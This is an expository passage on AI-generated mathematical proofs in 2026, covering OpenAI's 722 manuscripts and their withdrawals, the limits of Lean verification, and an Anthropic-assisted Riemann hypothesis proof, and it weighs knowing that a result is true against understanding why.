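The release of October 6, 2026 was much larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. By OpenAI's count, reported in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), the company had translated the main results of 300 out of 719 manuscripts (about 42%) into Lean, where a computer checked the proofs. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

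OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A company representative said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The first errors came to light within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to one wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)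 credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the true error rate could be much higher, because few people had read the manuscripts by then and some are very hard to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he worried most about the manuscripts with no Lean version, which are the majority. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can estimate how likely the model is to prove a new conjecture of a given kind, or how much its failure to prove one should count as evidence against the conjecture.

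A Lean version does not remove every doubt. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On September 8, OpenAI had published a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with its Lean version and found that they contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times. If he is right, people who believed the result because of the Lean check were correct, but the check gave them no reason to trust the paper's argument.

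The same article describes a case in which the public had even less evidence. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they checked it. For about a month, everyone else had only the company's word that a proof existed. When the committee released the manuscript, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it does not solve half of the prize problem, contrary to its promoters' claim. He noted that the committee's assessment mainly confirmed that the Lean version agreed with the written claims. Such a check does not show whether those claims answer the question physicists and mathematicians asked.

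In 2016, Critch used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an open conjecture. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's Claude model. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong, so the announcement by itself deserved little credence. But Alpöge also published 17 million lines of Lean code that anyone with a computer could run.

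A day later, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups ran several independent checking programs, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a wrong argument. They also examined an inert copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. People could then be about as sure of the hypothesis as of any long theorem, even though most of them had never seen Claude's argument in a readable form.

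The Clay Mathematics Institute sets stricter conditions for its million-dollar prize. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

### Knowing that a result is true and knowing why

Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so a correct proof could not make them much more confident. They wanted one mainly for the explanation it would contain. International Business Times reports that the mathematician Hector Pasten told Scientific American that such a proof, if people also understood it, would fill in a partly finished dictionary linking different fields. The Lean code establishes that the proof is correct, but it doesn't fill in the dictionary.

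Alpöge has not published a readable version of the argument, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times reports his warning that his own account of the parts Claude worked out "might make zero sense". He plans to study the argument and write it up properly.

One of OpenAI's October manuscripts contains a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the geometry of solutions to polynomial equations. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result spares him several technical difficulties in his own work, but that he doesn't know whether anybody understands the proof. If the result is true, he can use it as a premise, as earlier number theorists used the Riemann hypothesis, but he can't adapt the proof to other cases of the conjecture until somebody can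 follow it.
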